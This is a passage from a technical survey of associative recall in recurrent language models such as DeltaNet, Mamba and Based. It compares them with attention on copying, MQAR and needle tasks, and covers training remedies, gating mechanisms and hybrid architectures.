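These layers were trained only on recall. To test what ordinary training teaches, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained DeltaNet and softmax models a passage of web text twice in a row, supplying the correct preceding tokens for each prediction. With a 2,048-token passage, the two copies exactly fill the 4,096-token context used in training. At that length, the softmax model correctly predicted 95.4% of the tokens in the second copy, and DeltaNet only 56%. DeltaNet can predict about half the tokens of such text without having seen the passage, so the first copy improved its predictions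 very little.

Both models then received further training on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. DeltaNet reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens and the softmax model reached 100%. On longer passages, the softmax model fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet declined gradually and was still at 62% at 16,384. Another round of training, on passages of up to 16,384 tokens, raised DeltaNet to 98% at that length and 77% at 32,768, or about 25,000 correct tokens.

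The softmax model, which uses RoPE, still had every token of the longer passages in its cache, so its accuracy collapsed because lookup failed. Even before the copy training, its accuracy had fallen to 33% when the passage alone filled the training context length and the repetition extended beyond it.

The training that improved DeltaNet's recall also lowered its next-token accuracy from 49.4% to 22.4% on text it had not already seen in the context. The experiment therefore establishes that the state has room for long passages, but a model that has lost more than half of its ordinary predictive accuracy is not much use as a language model. Practical recall training has to preserve most of that accuracy.

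### Learning rates and model shape

Part of the difficulty is choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers usually try a few values and keep the best. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) examines how much this choice affects recall, using more than 3,000 training runs. Attention solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates and nearly perfectly at a few.

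A coarse search can miss such a narrow window. When Okpekpe and Orvieto used a finer grid than the one in *Zoology*, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width. Hyena also improved, but it still fell short of attention when the model was narrow. Tuning therefore explains some of the published gap, but not all of it for Hyena.

The shape of the model also made a large difference. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one transformer and three Mamba models on the copying task of Jelassi and colleagues:

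| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with RoPE | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Jelassi and colleagues had used the 24-layer shape, which gave Mamba as many parameters as the transformer but suits Mamba badly. Lack of memory can hardly explain why the deep model mostly failed, because the wide model that succeeded had about 30% less total state, assuming all the Mamba models had the same number of state entries per channel.

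DeltaNet tolerated a much wider range of learning rates than Mamba. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that this is because DeltaNet has no forget gate. The repeated decay from a forget gate weakens both a stored item and the training signal that travels back from a wrong answer to the step where the model stored the item. This hypothesis is consistent with Lindqvist and Orvieto's finding that gated layers learn MQAR more slowly than ungated ones.

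### Starting closer to attention

If decay hampers learning, starting training with very little decay might help. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) did this with Mamba in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*. They had noticed that Mamba layers that failed to copy used only recent tokens, while a single attention layer placed among them learned to attend to the matching position in the original string.

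Their method changes only the initial weights. It sets the decay so close to 1 that the state keeps almost everything, which makes the layer behave like linear attention. It also makes the query and key weights similar, so tokens with similar vectors match from the start and the model doesn't have to learn the comparison. For Mamba-2, the method also sets the short convolution to pass its input through unchanged. Training can later change all of these settings.

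With this start, a four-layer Mamba learned to copy strings within a few hundred steps, whereas earlier work had reported tens of thousands. The gain was clearest in how well models used their state. When trained on strings of 50 characters and tested on longer ones, a Mamba-2 with the new start and a state dimension of 32 performed about as well as one with the usual starting weights and a state dimension of 512, so the usual start left about fifteen sixteenths of the larger state unused. With the new start, Mamba-2 could also learn to copy strings of around 4,000 tokens, up from under 1,000, and its limit on MQAR rose from about 900 tokens to at least 1,800.

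Models still had trouble with strings much longer than those in training. Twice the length was often manageable, but not many times the length.

Trockman and colleagues also trained a Mamba to copy after it had been pretrained on ordinary text. It did about as well as a new model with the special initialization. Pretraining alone had given some layers of a larger Mamba much the same structure, with little decay and similar weights for keys and queries. Training on ordinary text evidently moves a fixed-state model some way towards recall.

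Both this study and Okpekpe and Orvieto's measured success on synthetic tasks. Neither tested whether a better learning rate or starting point would improve recall in a language model trained on text.

### Too little practice at a distance

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, separated the effects of several design choices by fixing the state at 1,024 entries and changing one component at a time. Their models are tiny, with a single layer and about 29,000 parameters in the main comparison, less than a ten-thousandth the size of Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models.

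The short convolution had the largest effect, though it adds about 500 parameters and no recurrent state. On lists of 32 pairs, it raised the accuracy of Gated DeltaNet from 51.8% to 98.3%, and that of a simple version of Mamba-2 from 15.1% to 59.2%. All models in this comparison were trained at the same learning rate. When each used its best rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without the convolution and 99.9% with it, so most of the original gap came from poor tuning. The simple Mamba-2 never exceeded 17.2% without the convolution.

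That result seems to contradict Okpekpe and Orvieto, whose well-tuned one-layer Mamba scored 98% without its convolution. Memory size may explain the disagreement. When Boesch and Wee used models with 16 times as much state, every variant solved every setting, which suggests the convolution matters most when memory is limited.

The second experiment shows a failure that has little to do with memory. A two-layer model reads four key-value pairs, then a stretch of distracting tokens, then one of the four keys, and must give that key's value. At a total length of 64 tokens, versions of Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 all scored between 1.7% and 1.8%, while guessing gives 1.9% and attention scored 100%. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, because the same kind of Gated DeltaNet layer had stored 32 pairs almost perfectly. Forgetting is also unlikely, because accuracy was equally bad at 64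 and 256 tokens, and forgetting should have done less harm at the shorter length.

Boesch and Wee argue that the models never learned what to store. A fixed-state model has to write the four pairs into its state and keep the distractors from overwriting them. Its only feedback is whether its final answer was right, which is a weak training signal for dozens of earlier decisions about what to write. A transformer avoids this problem because later tokens cannot overwrite earlier ones in its attention cache, so it only has to learn to look things up. A fixed-state model must learn to store and look up together, and neither skill improves its answers without the other.

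If this account is right, adding easier examples to training should help, since a model can learn to store and look up a pair when the query follows almost immediately. Boesch and Wee therefore trained with random distances between the pairs and the query, from zero to the maximum, and always tested at the maximum. With the same architecture and number of training steps, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100%.

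Seven of ten runs trained with varied distances passed 80% accuracy, compared with one of ten trained with more queries per sequence but only the full distance. These models read the sequence in both directions. When Boesch and Wee tried a version that reads only from left to right, as most language models do, five of ten runs succeeded.

Longer sequences needed a more careful schedule. At 256 tokens, training with random distances failed in all nine attempts, but increasing the distance gradually worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, a gradual increase on a fixed timetable failed in all six attempts. When the distance increased only while the model was answering well, all six attempts succeeded with the same number of training steps. The fixed timetable had failed because it increased the distance faster than the model could learn, not because the sequences were too long.

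Boesch and Wee also summarise a companion study in which they applied the method to recurrent language models converted from transformers, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The adaptive schedule worked in all three runs at the smaller size and in two of three at the larger. But every successful model dropped to chance when tested on tokens that had not appeared in the recall training. The models had learned to look up particular symbols, which is much less useful than looking up anything in the text.

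### Broader training objectives

A model is more likely to learn general recall if it is trained to recall from varied text throughout pretraining. In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that next-token prediction provides too little of this training. A model can predict most tokens from the few words before them, and developers usually remove duplicated passages from training data, which leaves fewer opportunities to learn copying.

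The method mixes next-token prediction with exercises in which the model has to reproduce a passage, put shuffled text back in order or fill in missing spans. In another exercise, selective copying, the model receives the words on either side of a span and must find the span in the text. Given "Birds" and "the", it has to extract "sing in" from "Birds sing in the morning." A small controller model adjusts the mixture during training, based on which exercises have recently led to progress.

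Blouir and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Hawk, a recurrent model with forget gates, on 32 billion tokens. They then briefly trained all their models on phone books in the same way and tested them on books of 750 to 800 entries, about 16,000 tokens long. Hawk with ordinary pretraining did badly even when asked for a single phone number, despite extensive tuning. Hawk pretrained with the Birdie exercises found a single number correctly in each of 1,024 phone books. Its accuracy fell as the number of phone numbers requested rose to 32, while the transformers remained accurate.

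The benefit depended on the choice of exercises. In a second, simpler recurrent model, neither a standard mixture of infilling and continuation nor a fixed mixture of all the exercises produced this ability. General knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, with Hawk averaging 39.1% over 21 standard tasks after ordinary pretraining and 39.0% after a left-to-right version of Birdie.

On questions about encyclopedia paragraphs, the same left-to-right version raised the share of Hawk's responses containing the right answer from 16.6% to 27.2%. The full method reached 55.8%, but it also lets half the layers process the passage backwards, so most of that gain came from this change. The transformer scored 63.6% with ordinary training and 76.1% with Birdie.

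### Repeated sentences and weighted tokens

Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two gentler ways of making recall count for more, both of which keep next-token prediction as the only task. Only 1.7% of tokens in their web text are AR hits, so a model can reduce its average loss in many other ways before it has to learn recall.

Sentence repetition copies spans of text, averaging 64 tokens, to later points in the same context. With a target of 10% copied tokens, the share of AR hits rises to 2.86%. The model still predicts one token at a time, but sometimes an earlier passage contains the exact tokens that come next.

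The other method leaves the text alone and gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts better with a long context than with a short one. At each token, the method compares the probability the model assigns with the full context to the probability it assigns within a window of at most 512 tokens:

$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{full}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{short}}(y_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\min(e^{\Delta_i},\,5) & \text{if } \Delta_i > 1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

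Here $y_i$ is the correct token and $w_i$ is its weight in the training loss. If the full context raises the probability of "kitchen" from 10% to 40%, then $e^{\Delta_i}$ is 4 and the token counts four times as much as an ordinary one. A rise from 10% to 20% is below the threshold, so the weight stays at 1. A token can also get extra weight only if the short window contains at least 128 tokens, because otherwise it could qualify merely because the window has just begun. Dividing the training loss by the total weight keeps the average weight at one.

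This method, called Thresholded LongCE, can only reinforce recall that has already begun to develop. If the model doesn't yet use a distant cue, the two probabilities are equal and the token gets no extra weight. Repetition doesn't require the model to be using the cue already, which may be one reason the methods work well together.

Lindqvist and Orvieto applied both methods during the last 20% of training, without changing the architecture, state size or number of training tokens. The combination raised average accuracy across the four fixed-state models by 18.5 percentage points on the two document-extraction tasks and by 5.2 points on four question-answering tasks. Perplexity on two standard text sets rose by 2.0. They also trained one Kimi Delta Attention model with both methods from the beginning. In the table, "exact cue" is the average over all six tasks when the prompt is the four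 words before the answer.

| Model and training | Extraction | Questions | Exact cue | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta, ordinary | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% | 27.8 |
| Kimi Delta, both methods in last 20% | 39.1% | 35.1% | 66.1% | 29.7 |
| Kimi Delta, both methods throughout | 48.9% | 36.2% | not reported | 29.6 |
| Softmax, ordinary | 52.1% | 29.3% | 68.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both methods in last 20% | 65.4% | 36.1% | 81.5% | 32.8 |

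After recall training from the start, Kimi Delta Attention comes within about 3 points of the ordinary softmax model on extraction, beats it on questions, and still has slightly lower perplexity. Recall training from the start raises perplexity no more than the shorter treatment does, even though more repeated text has replaced new text. This suggests that the increase comes mainly from the change in what training rewards. These results come from one training run per setting, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

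More repetition helps only up to a point. When the target rose from 10% to 22% of tokens, Kimi Delta Attention's extraction accuracy improved by only one more point, and the harm to ordinary prediction nearly doubled. At 58%, recall got worse. Giving AR hits five times the normal weight raised extraction accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 8.5 for Thresholded LongCE. AR hits are a convenient way to measure recall in text, but training on them directly seems to transfer less well to other recall tasks.

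### Softmax needs less help

Comparing a specially trained Kimi Delta Attention model with an ordinary softmax model is arguably unfair. The softmax model learned to copy from the same text without special training, and it also improves when it gets that training. With both methods used in the last 20% of training, the softmax model's lead on extraction shrinks only from 31 points to 26. With exact cues, it shrinks from 25 points to 15.

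The loss on AR hits follows a similar pattern. When the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back, all four fixed-state models had a lower loss after recall training than the softmax model had after ordinary training. The softmax model with recall training still beat them by 0.22 to 0.34 nats, but this gap was 30% to 40% smaller than the 0.33 to 0.56 nats after ordinary training.

I think this reply is right about ease of learning.

 

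Attention models learn recall from ordinary text, while fixed-state models of the same size need extra training and then predict text slightly less well. DeltaNet reached 99.8% accuracy after copy training without a larger state, so the need for extra training doesn't show that fixed-state models lack the memory. Attention models also don't learn every kind of recall unaided. The softmax model failed on passages longer than its training context, and in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments a one-layer attention model scored 2% on MQAR, while a well-tuned one-layer Mamba scored 99%.

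### Correct tokens and complete answers

Most of the gains so far are on single tokens or short answers. Lindqvist and Orvieto also ran needle tests on texts of up to about 8,000 tokens and scored the models in two ways. One score counts the tokens a model predicts correctly when it is given the correct preceding tokens of the answer. The other requires the model to write the whole answer by itself.

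On long identifiers in a 4,000-token text, Kimi Delta Attention with ordinary training got 91% of the tokens right but only 5% of the complete answers. As in copying, small error rates on single tokens add up over a long answer.

Recall training from the start raised Kimi Delta Attention's average scores over three text lengths. Token accuracy rose from 91.9% to 98.1%, and the share of complete answers rose from 37.2% to 54.4% with the standard prompt and from 53.1% to 83.8% with an exact cue. The larger gain with exact cues is unsurprising, because repeated sentences give the model practice at that kind of lookup.

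Other results were erratic. One test hid a number in 4,000 tokens of ordinary prose. After both methods were used in the last 20% of training, the share of Gated DeltaNet's answers that were fully correct fell from 72% to 4% when the prompt ended in a colon, but rose from 62% to 88% with an exact cue. Token accuracy with the colon prompt fell only from 95% to 88%, too little to explain the loss of correct answers if errors were spread evenly. The model may have made an error at the same point in nearly every answer. For example, if it missed only the first token of every eight-token answer, token accuracy would be about 88%, but no answer would be fully correct.

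Text length doesn't explain these failures either. On the same test with the standard prompt, the Kimi Delta Attention model trained on recall throughout gave the complete number 99% of the time at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. Its token accuracy at 4,000 tokens was 95%, so the number was usually still recoverable from the state when the model failed to write it out.

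## What recall needs besides memory

A model can have enough memory to store an item and plenty of training on recall, yet still lack an operation that recall requires. In the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 B, the right answer is 3. The model has to join the first B to the 3 beside it (binding), because the token 3 alone contains no information about B. It also has to find the stored pair whose key equals the current token, however far back it is (matching by content), and read out the 3 without blending in the 4 and the 6 (selection). Attention layers perform all three operations, so a model without attention needs another way to perform each one.

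### Binding a value to its key

A single attention layer cannot bind B to the 3 that follows it. In the first layer of a transformer, the key and value at each position depend only on the token and its position. The query from the second B would match the first B, but the value stored there encodes B, not 3.

Transformers solve this with two layers. A head in the first layer attends from every token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position of the 3 now holds "3, preceded by B". A head in the second layer uses the "preceded by" part as its key, so the query B matches that position and the head returns 3. Researchers call this two-step process induction.

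Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested which architectures use induction, using the same two-layer models whose recall scores appear earlier. They first replaced the relevant key with another one, so that the final query no longer matched anything and the probability of the right answer dropped to a few percent. Then they reran the altered sequence, but at one position they replaced the activation between the two layers with the one from the original sequence. If doing this at the value's position restores the right answer, the first layer must have already written the key there, as induction requires. If doing it at the final query restores the answer, the first layer had already retrieved the answer without the second.

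The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for models of width 64.

| Architecture | Original | Key replaced | Transplant at key | Transplant at value | Transplant at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 99.9 | 6.4 |
| Based | 98.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 5.7 |
| Mamba | 79.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 79.4 |
| DeltaNet | 85.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 85.3 |

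Attention and Based use two-layer induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet finish the lookup in the first layer. Something inside Mamba's first layer must therefore do the binding, and further experiments suggested it was the short convolution. The convolution's filter covers four tokens by default. Mamba still learned the task with a two-token filter, just enough to include the previous token, but failed with a one-token filter or no convolution. Based also failed without its short convolution.

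Transplants at the output of the convolution showed that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any real extent, information about the key B moved to the C, one position past the value 3. In the other model, it moved to the 3, as in Koren and colleagues' theoretical circuit. A four-token filter at C reaches both the B and the 3, so the layer can store the pair from there. Aryaman Arora and colleagues count this as a form of induction too, because one component joins the key to the value and another looks the pair up later.

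The convolution makes binding easier to learn, as Boesch and Wee's experiments also suggest, but it may not be necessary. Okpekpe and Orvieto's well-tuned one-layer Mamba nearly solved MQAR without it. This may be because Mamba can also combine two tokens through its decay, which it computes from the current token and multiplies into what earlier tokens left in the state.

A short filter helps little when the key and value are far apart, as they can be in Associative Treecall, the task with a random grammar. Yet Mamba learned this task even without its convolution. At width 256 it scored 93.4%, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Here a transplant at the value restored most of the performance, so Mamba had learned two-layer induction, with a recurrent layer doing what attention does in a transformer. The task's predictable pairings inflate all the scores, but the transplants still show where the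 key's information went.

Binding therefore does not require attention. Attention benefits from a short convolution too. Aryaman Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single attention layer could learn induction once it had a convolution of length two.

### Matching by content

Attention weights earlier positions by their content, while a convolution with a fixed filter weights them only by distance. In the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 B A, the answer for the second B is three places back, and the answer for the second A is six places back. A filter with weight at both distances would retrieve both answers, but it would also retrieve the first A along with the 3, and the C along with the 4. Gating could discard the unwanted tokens if the layer kept each distance in its own channel, but the number of channels would then have to grow with the number of possible distances. This is a likely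 reason why the two-layer gated convolutions in *Zoology* needed a width at least equal to the sequence length.

Simran Arora and colleagues support that experiment with theorems about MQAR. In these, $N$ is the length of the text and $c$ is the size of the vocabulary:

- Attention can solve the task with a fixed number of layers and on the order of $c^2$ parameters, however long the text is. It doesn't need the softmax for this.
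- A gated convolution with fixed filters can solve it with roughly $N \log c$ parameters, but the number of layers grows with a power of $\log N$.
- A gated convolution that computes its filters from the input needs only a fixed number of layers, if the matching tokens in a text lie at no more than $t$ different distances. It uses on the order of $tNc$ parameters.

These theorems give only sufficient conditions. None proves that fixed filters must be as wide as the text is long, a relationship that comes from the experiment. The construction for fixed filters starts from an ordinary search program, which keeps a sorted list of the tokens so far and looks up each new one. A network that copied the program step by step would need about one layer per token. The construction instead divides the text into blocks whose lengths are powers of two and searches them in parallel, which greatly reduces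 the number of layers. The models in the experiment had only two layers, too few for this construction, so extra width was probably their only alternative.

Hand-written filters removed most of the need for width. Simran Arora and colleagues also tried a version based on autocorrelation, which compares the sequence with shifted copies of itself and gives a large value wherever a shift lines up similar tokens. Unlike the hand-written filters, this version could in principle learn inexact matches. It needed less width than fixed filters but more than the hand-written ones.

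Both versions compute one filter from the whole sequence, including tokens after the one the model is predicting, which is a serious drawback for language models. Attention avoids this by computing a separate set of weights at every position, using only that position and earlier ones.

Linear attention also matches tokens by content. Its weight for an earlier token is $q_t^\top k_i$, which depends on the content of both tokens, and the matching works at any distance. Mamba and DeltaNet also compute their keys and queries from the input. So the lack of content matching explains much of the gap between attention and the gated convolutions of 2023, but it can't explain why the newer recurrent models fall behind attention.

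### Selecting one item

Softmax attention selects items during retrieval by giving much more weight to those whose keys score higher. If the right key scores 8 and a similar but wrong key scores 4, the right item gets about 55 times as much weight as the wrong one. In linear attention, it gets only twice as much.

Based falls between the two. *Just read twice* (Simran Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) explains that Based replaces the exponential of a score $x$ with the approximation $1 + x + x^2/2$, which turns the scores of 8 and 4 into weights of 41 and 13. A fixed-size state can compute this approximation exactly, because the squared term is itself a dot product between longer vectors that contain every product of two entries. A key with 16 entries becomes one with 273, and the state grows by the same factor, about 17. A fixed-state model can therefore read more sharply, but it needs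 more memory to do so.

Recurrent models with forget gates also select as they write, by deciding how much of the old state to keep. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, identify two ways in which this goes wrong. One is recency bias. They measure an earlier token's influence by how much the current output changes when that token's input changes slightly, and prove that in a single layer

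$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\big(e^{-\kappa (t-s)}\big), \qquad \kappa = \Theta\big(\log (1/A_{\max})\big)$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest decay factor that the layer applies to any entry of its state. Influence thus falls exponentially with distance. The theorem assumes that each entry shrinks by its own factor, strictly between 0 and 1. It covers Mamba and Gated Linear Attention, but not plain linear attention, which has no decay, or the delta rule, which doesn't shrink the state entry by entry.

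Exponential decay can still be slow, as it was in most channels of Lindqvist and Orvieto's gated copying models. The theorem establishes that the decay is exponential, but training determines the rate.

Some large models show the bias. Wang and colleagues hid a statement at different places in long documents, and made it false so that the models couldn't rely on knowledge from training. Mistral-7B, a transformer, found it about equally well everywhere. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end than near the beginning.

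They also trained models to classify small images, given as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Random noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Noise in the first 32 pixels cut it only to 65.8%. The transformer was more sensitive to noise in the first pixels than in the last.

In language tasks, Mamba probably favors early items as well as recent ones. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) tests recall from lists of sentences such as "Mike likes Todd" and reports better recall of items at the beginning and end. The small Mamba models of Pantazopoulos and colleagues learned positions at both ends of a sequence before those in the middle.

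The other problem is over-smoothing, which means that the vectors for different tokens become too similar to tell apart. Wang and colleagues prove that, under conditions that make the state behave like a running average,

$$\max_{t,s}\|h_t - h_s\|_\infty \le \big(1 - A_{\min}^{T-1}\big)\, \max_{t,s}\|b_t - b_s\|_\infty$$

where $h_t$ is the state at position $t$, $b_t$ is what the token there contributes before scaling, $A_{\min}$ is the smallest decay factor and $T$ is the length of the text. If every factor is at least 0.9999 and the text has 1,000 tokens, any two states differ by less than a tenth of the largest difference between contributions. If the smallest factor is 0.99, the bound hardly restricts them at all.

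Each added layer can repeat the blurring. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, Wang and colleagues found that token vectors became similar much faster from layer to layer than in a same-sized transformer. They also trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers. More depth helped up to a point on contexts of 8,192 tokens, but on contexts of 2,048 tokens, models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16. This may partly explain why Okpekpe and Orvieto's wide, shallow Mamba copied much better than their narrow, deep one.

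Slower decay reduces recency bias but increases smoothing. Wang and colleagues therefore fix one entry's decay factor at 1, so that its contents never decay, and another's at 0, so that it holds only the current token. The model learns the remaining decay factors. The table shows Mamba's accuracy on MQAR, in percent.

| Fixed entries | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
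| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| One that never forgets | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| One that keeps only the current token | 4 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| Both | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

With 256 pairs, fixing both entries removed almost three quarters of the four-layer model's errors without enlarging its state. Adding layers to the ordinary model had not helped.

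### When the question comes first

If memory were the only obstacle, even a very small state should be enough when the question comes before the text.

*Just read twice* develops this idea with a problem called set disjointness. A model reads a set of tokens A, then a set B, and must decide whether they share a token. If A has 4 tokens and B has 768, the model can store the 4 and check each later token against them. In the opposite order, it must store 768. Simran Arora, Timalsina and colleagues show that this problem is essentially equivalent to recall, with the stored keys as one set and the queries as the other. In their experiments, small Based models were more accurate when the shorter set came first, and the difference tended to be larger when the state was small.

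Users can't always put the question first, but they can repeat the whole prompt, so that the model has processed the question before it reaches the text a second time. The researchers prove that a slight variant of Based can then solve set disjointness with memory proportional to the size of the smaller set, whichever order the sets come in. With any fixed number of repetitions, the memory needed still grows at least that fast, so a long list of questions about a long text would still need a large state.

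They tested repetition on 16 pretrained recurrent models, with six question-answering and extraction tasks and documents cut to about 1,000 tokens. Average accuracy rose by 11.0 percentage points. These are the averages for three models with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 50 billion tokens:

| Model | Prompt once | Prompt twice |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 |
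| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 |

When Mamba reads the prompt twice, it comes within 1.3 points of the transformer reading it once. This can be a fair comparison on compute, because a recurrent model still uses little compute when it reads the prompt twice. On an input of 32,768 tokens, Based processed the doubled prompt about 12 times as fast as an efficient implementation of attention processed the prompt once.

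The result is weaker evidence about memory. The transformer gained 10.0 points from the second reading and Mamba 11.8, so the gap between them shrank only from 13.1 points to 11.3. The transformer's cache already held the whole document after one reading, so lack of storage can't explain its gain. But each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so the first reading couldn't take the question into account. Both architectures may have benefited mainly from processing the text again with the question available. On FDA, the extraction task with medical-device documents, Mamba rose from 41.9% to 55.7%, but the transformer reached 89.2%.

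The same researchers built a recurrent model, JRT-RNN, that processes the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt as a block, so each token there can use information from both earlier and later ones. At 1.3 billion parameters it averaged 49.5%, compared with 51.4% for a transformer and 42.6% for Based. Part of this score came from processing short documents twice. On FDA documents of about 2,000 tokens, which are longer than the block, it scored 55.2% and the transformer 79.7%. JRT-RNN is also not attention-free, because it includes some sliding-window attention over 128 tokens, like the Based language models it builds on.

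### Knowing the question but missing the answer

A more direct test puts the question before the text and shows the text only once. Waleffe and colleagues did this by giving the name before the phone book. Yarden and colleagues investigated why Mamba still makes mistakes in this order, and why it does much better when the word "target" marks the right entry. They used the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 from Waleffe and colleagues' study and Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model for code.

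Storage space can't be the obstacle here, because each layer's state contains about a million numbers and the task requires the model to keep one phone number.

Yarden and colleagues' explanation centres on Mamba's gate, $\Delta_t$. The state update multiplies the old state by $e^{\Delta_t A}$, where $A$ is negative, and the new input by $\Delta_t B_t$. A high gate value writes the current token strongly and erases much of the old state, while a low value leaves the state nearly unchanged. To keep the right number, the model needs high gate values on that number's digits and low values on all later entries.

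They first tested whether the answer was missing from the state or just hard to read out. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 possible professions and trained linear classifiers to identify the right profession from the state. The classifiers did better, and succeeded at earlier layers, when the entry carried the marker, so the unmarked entry was stored less well.

Next, they copied gate values from each version of the prompt to the other, but only for the ten digits of the right phone number. With the gate values from the marked version, accuracy on the unmarked version rose almost to the marked level, and copying in the other direction lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. Multiplying the gate values on those digits by a suitable constant brought accuracy close to 100%, while shrinking them brought it close to zero. This is strong evidence that the state and the readout were adequate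 and that the gates caused the failures. Changing the gate values this way isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers had to know in advance where the answer was.

The gates fail because they receive the relevant information too late. A layer computes its gate from the current token's vector alone, so that vector must already encode that the entry belongs to the requested person. With the marker, a linear classifier could detect this within one or two layers. Without it, detection took nearly ten layers to reach its full level, and the gates took several more to reflect it. Yet transplanting gate values had most of its effect in the early and middle layers. Some of the layers that should have stored the right entry had therefore processed it like any other before the gates could distinguish it.

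These results don't contradict the theorem in *Just read twice*, which shows that a suitable model with a small memory exists, not that a pretrained Mamba behaves like one. The experiments are compatible too, because those in *Just read twice* measure how much a second reading helps, while these examine the failures that remain when the question comes first. The tasks also differ, since phone-book entries all look alike except for the name, and a model that reads a document twice starts its second reading with traces of the first in its state.

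The main disagreement is about what causes the gap. *Just read twice* attributes it to limited memory and predicts that knowing the question will reduce the demand on that memory. Yarden and colleagues show that a model can know the question, have ample memory and still not store the answer. The transformer's similar gain from a second reading also suggests that memory is only part of the explanation.

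Late recognition may be avoidable, since the small Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues trained only on query-first lookup solved it perfectly. Yarden and colleagues don't settle whether the cause is ordinary training, which mostly rewards the use of nearby context, or a gate that depends only on the current token's vector. Waleffe and colleagues expected further training on phone books to help. A transformer can wait until it writes the answer to choose among the entries, because it stores them all.

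## How much attention is enough, and what can replace it

Wen and colleagues' theorem about adding a single attention layer suggests that a model may not need attention in every layer to recall well. Researchers have tested how much attention they can remove, first by keeping it in only a few layers, then in only a few heads, and finally by removing it entirely.

### A few attention layers

After Mamba-2's poor phone-book results, Waleffe and colleagues combined it with some attention layers. To choose how many, they trained small 24-layer models with different shares of attention. Loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers used it. Their 8-billion-parameter hybrid has 56 layers: 4 attention, 24 Mamba-2 and 28 MLP. The MLP layers process each token on its own, so attention makes up one in seven of the layers that can move information between tokens.

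With those four layers, the hybrid passed the recall tests that Mamba-2 had failed. It looked up numbers without error in phone books of up to 5,500 tokens, although it was trained on contexts of only 4,096. The table gives the average score on RULER's eight needle tasks. The scores in the last two rows were measured after extra training on longer texts.

| Text length | Mamba-2 | Transformer | Hybrid |
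|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 tokens | 53.1 | 89.8 | 96.5 |
| about 16,000 tokens | not reported | 82.4 | 91.1 |
| about 32,000 tokens | not reported | 75.0 | 88.0 |

Mamba-2 alone did far worse, so the hybrid's lead over the transformer is little evidence that Mamba-2 layers retrieve better than attention. Position encoding may explain part of the lead. The transformer uses RoPE, which has trouble with long texts, while the hybrid has no position encoding because its recurrent layers read the tokens in order and can pass that information on. After training on longer texts, a smaller hybrid scored slightly better on benchmarks without RoPE than with it.

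Many later hybrids keep more attention than this, typically one layer in four. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines Kimi Delta Attention with multi-head latent attention, a form of full attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. The model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. *Kimi Linear* reports that this hybrid scored 84.3 on RULER with 128,000-token texts, while a model trained the same way with full attention throughout scored 81.3. A hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in place of Kimi Delta Attention scored 80.5, so changing the recurrent layer made as much difference as switching between the hybrid and full attention. The hybrid also cut the KV cache by up to 75%.

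Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size and training. The table shows both models' RULER scores after they had learned to handle longer texts.

| Text length | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
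| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

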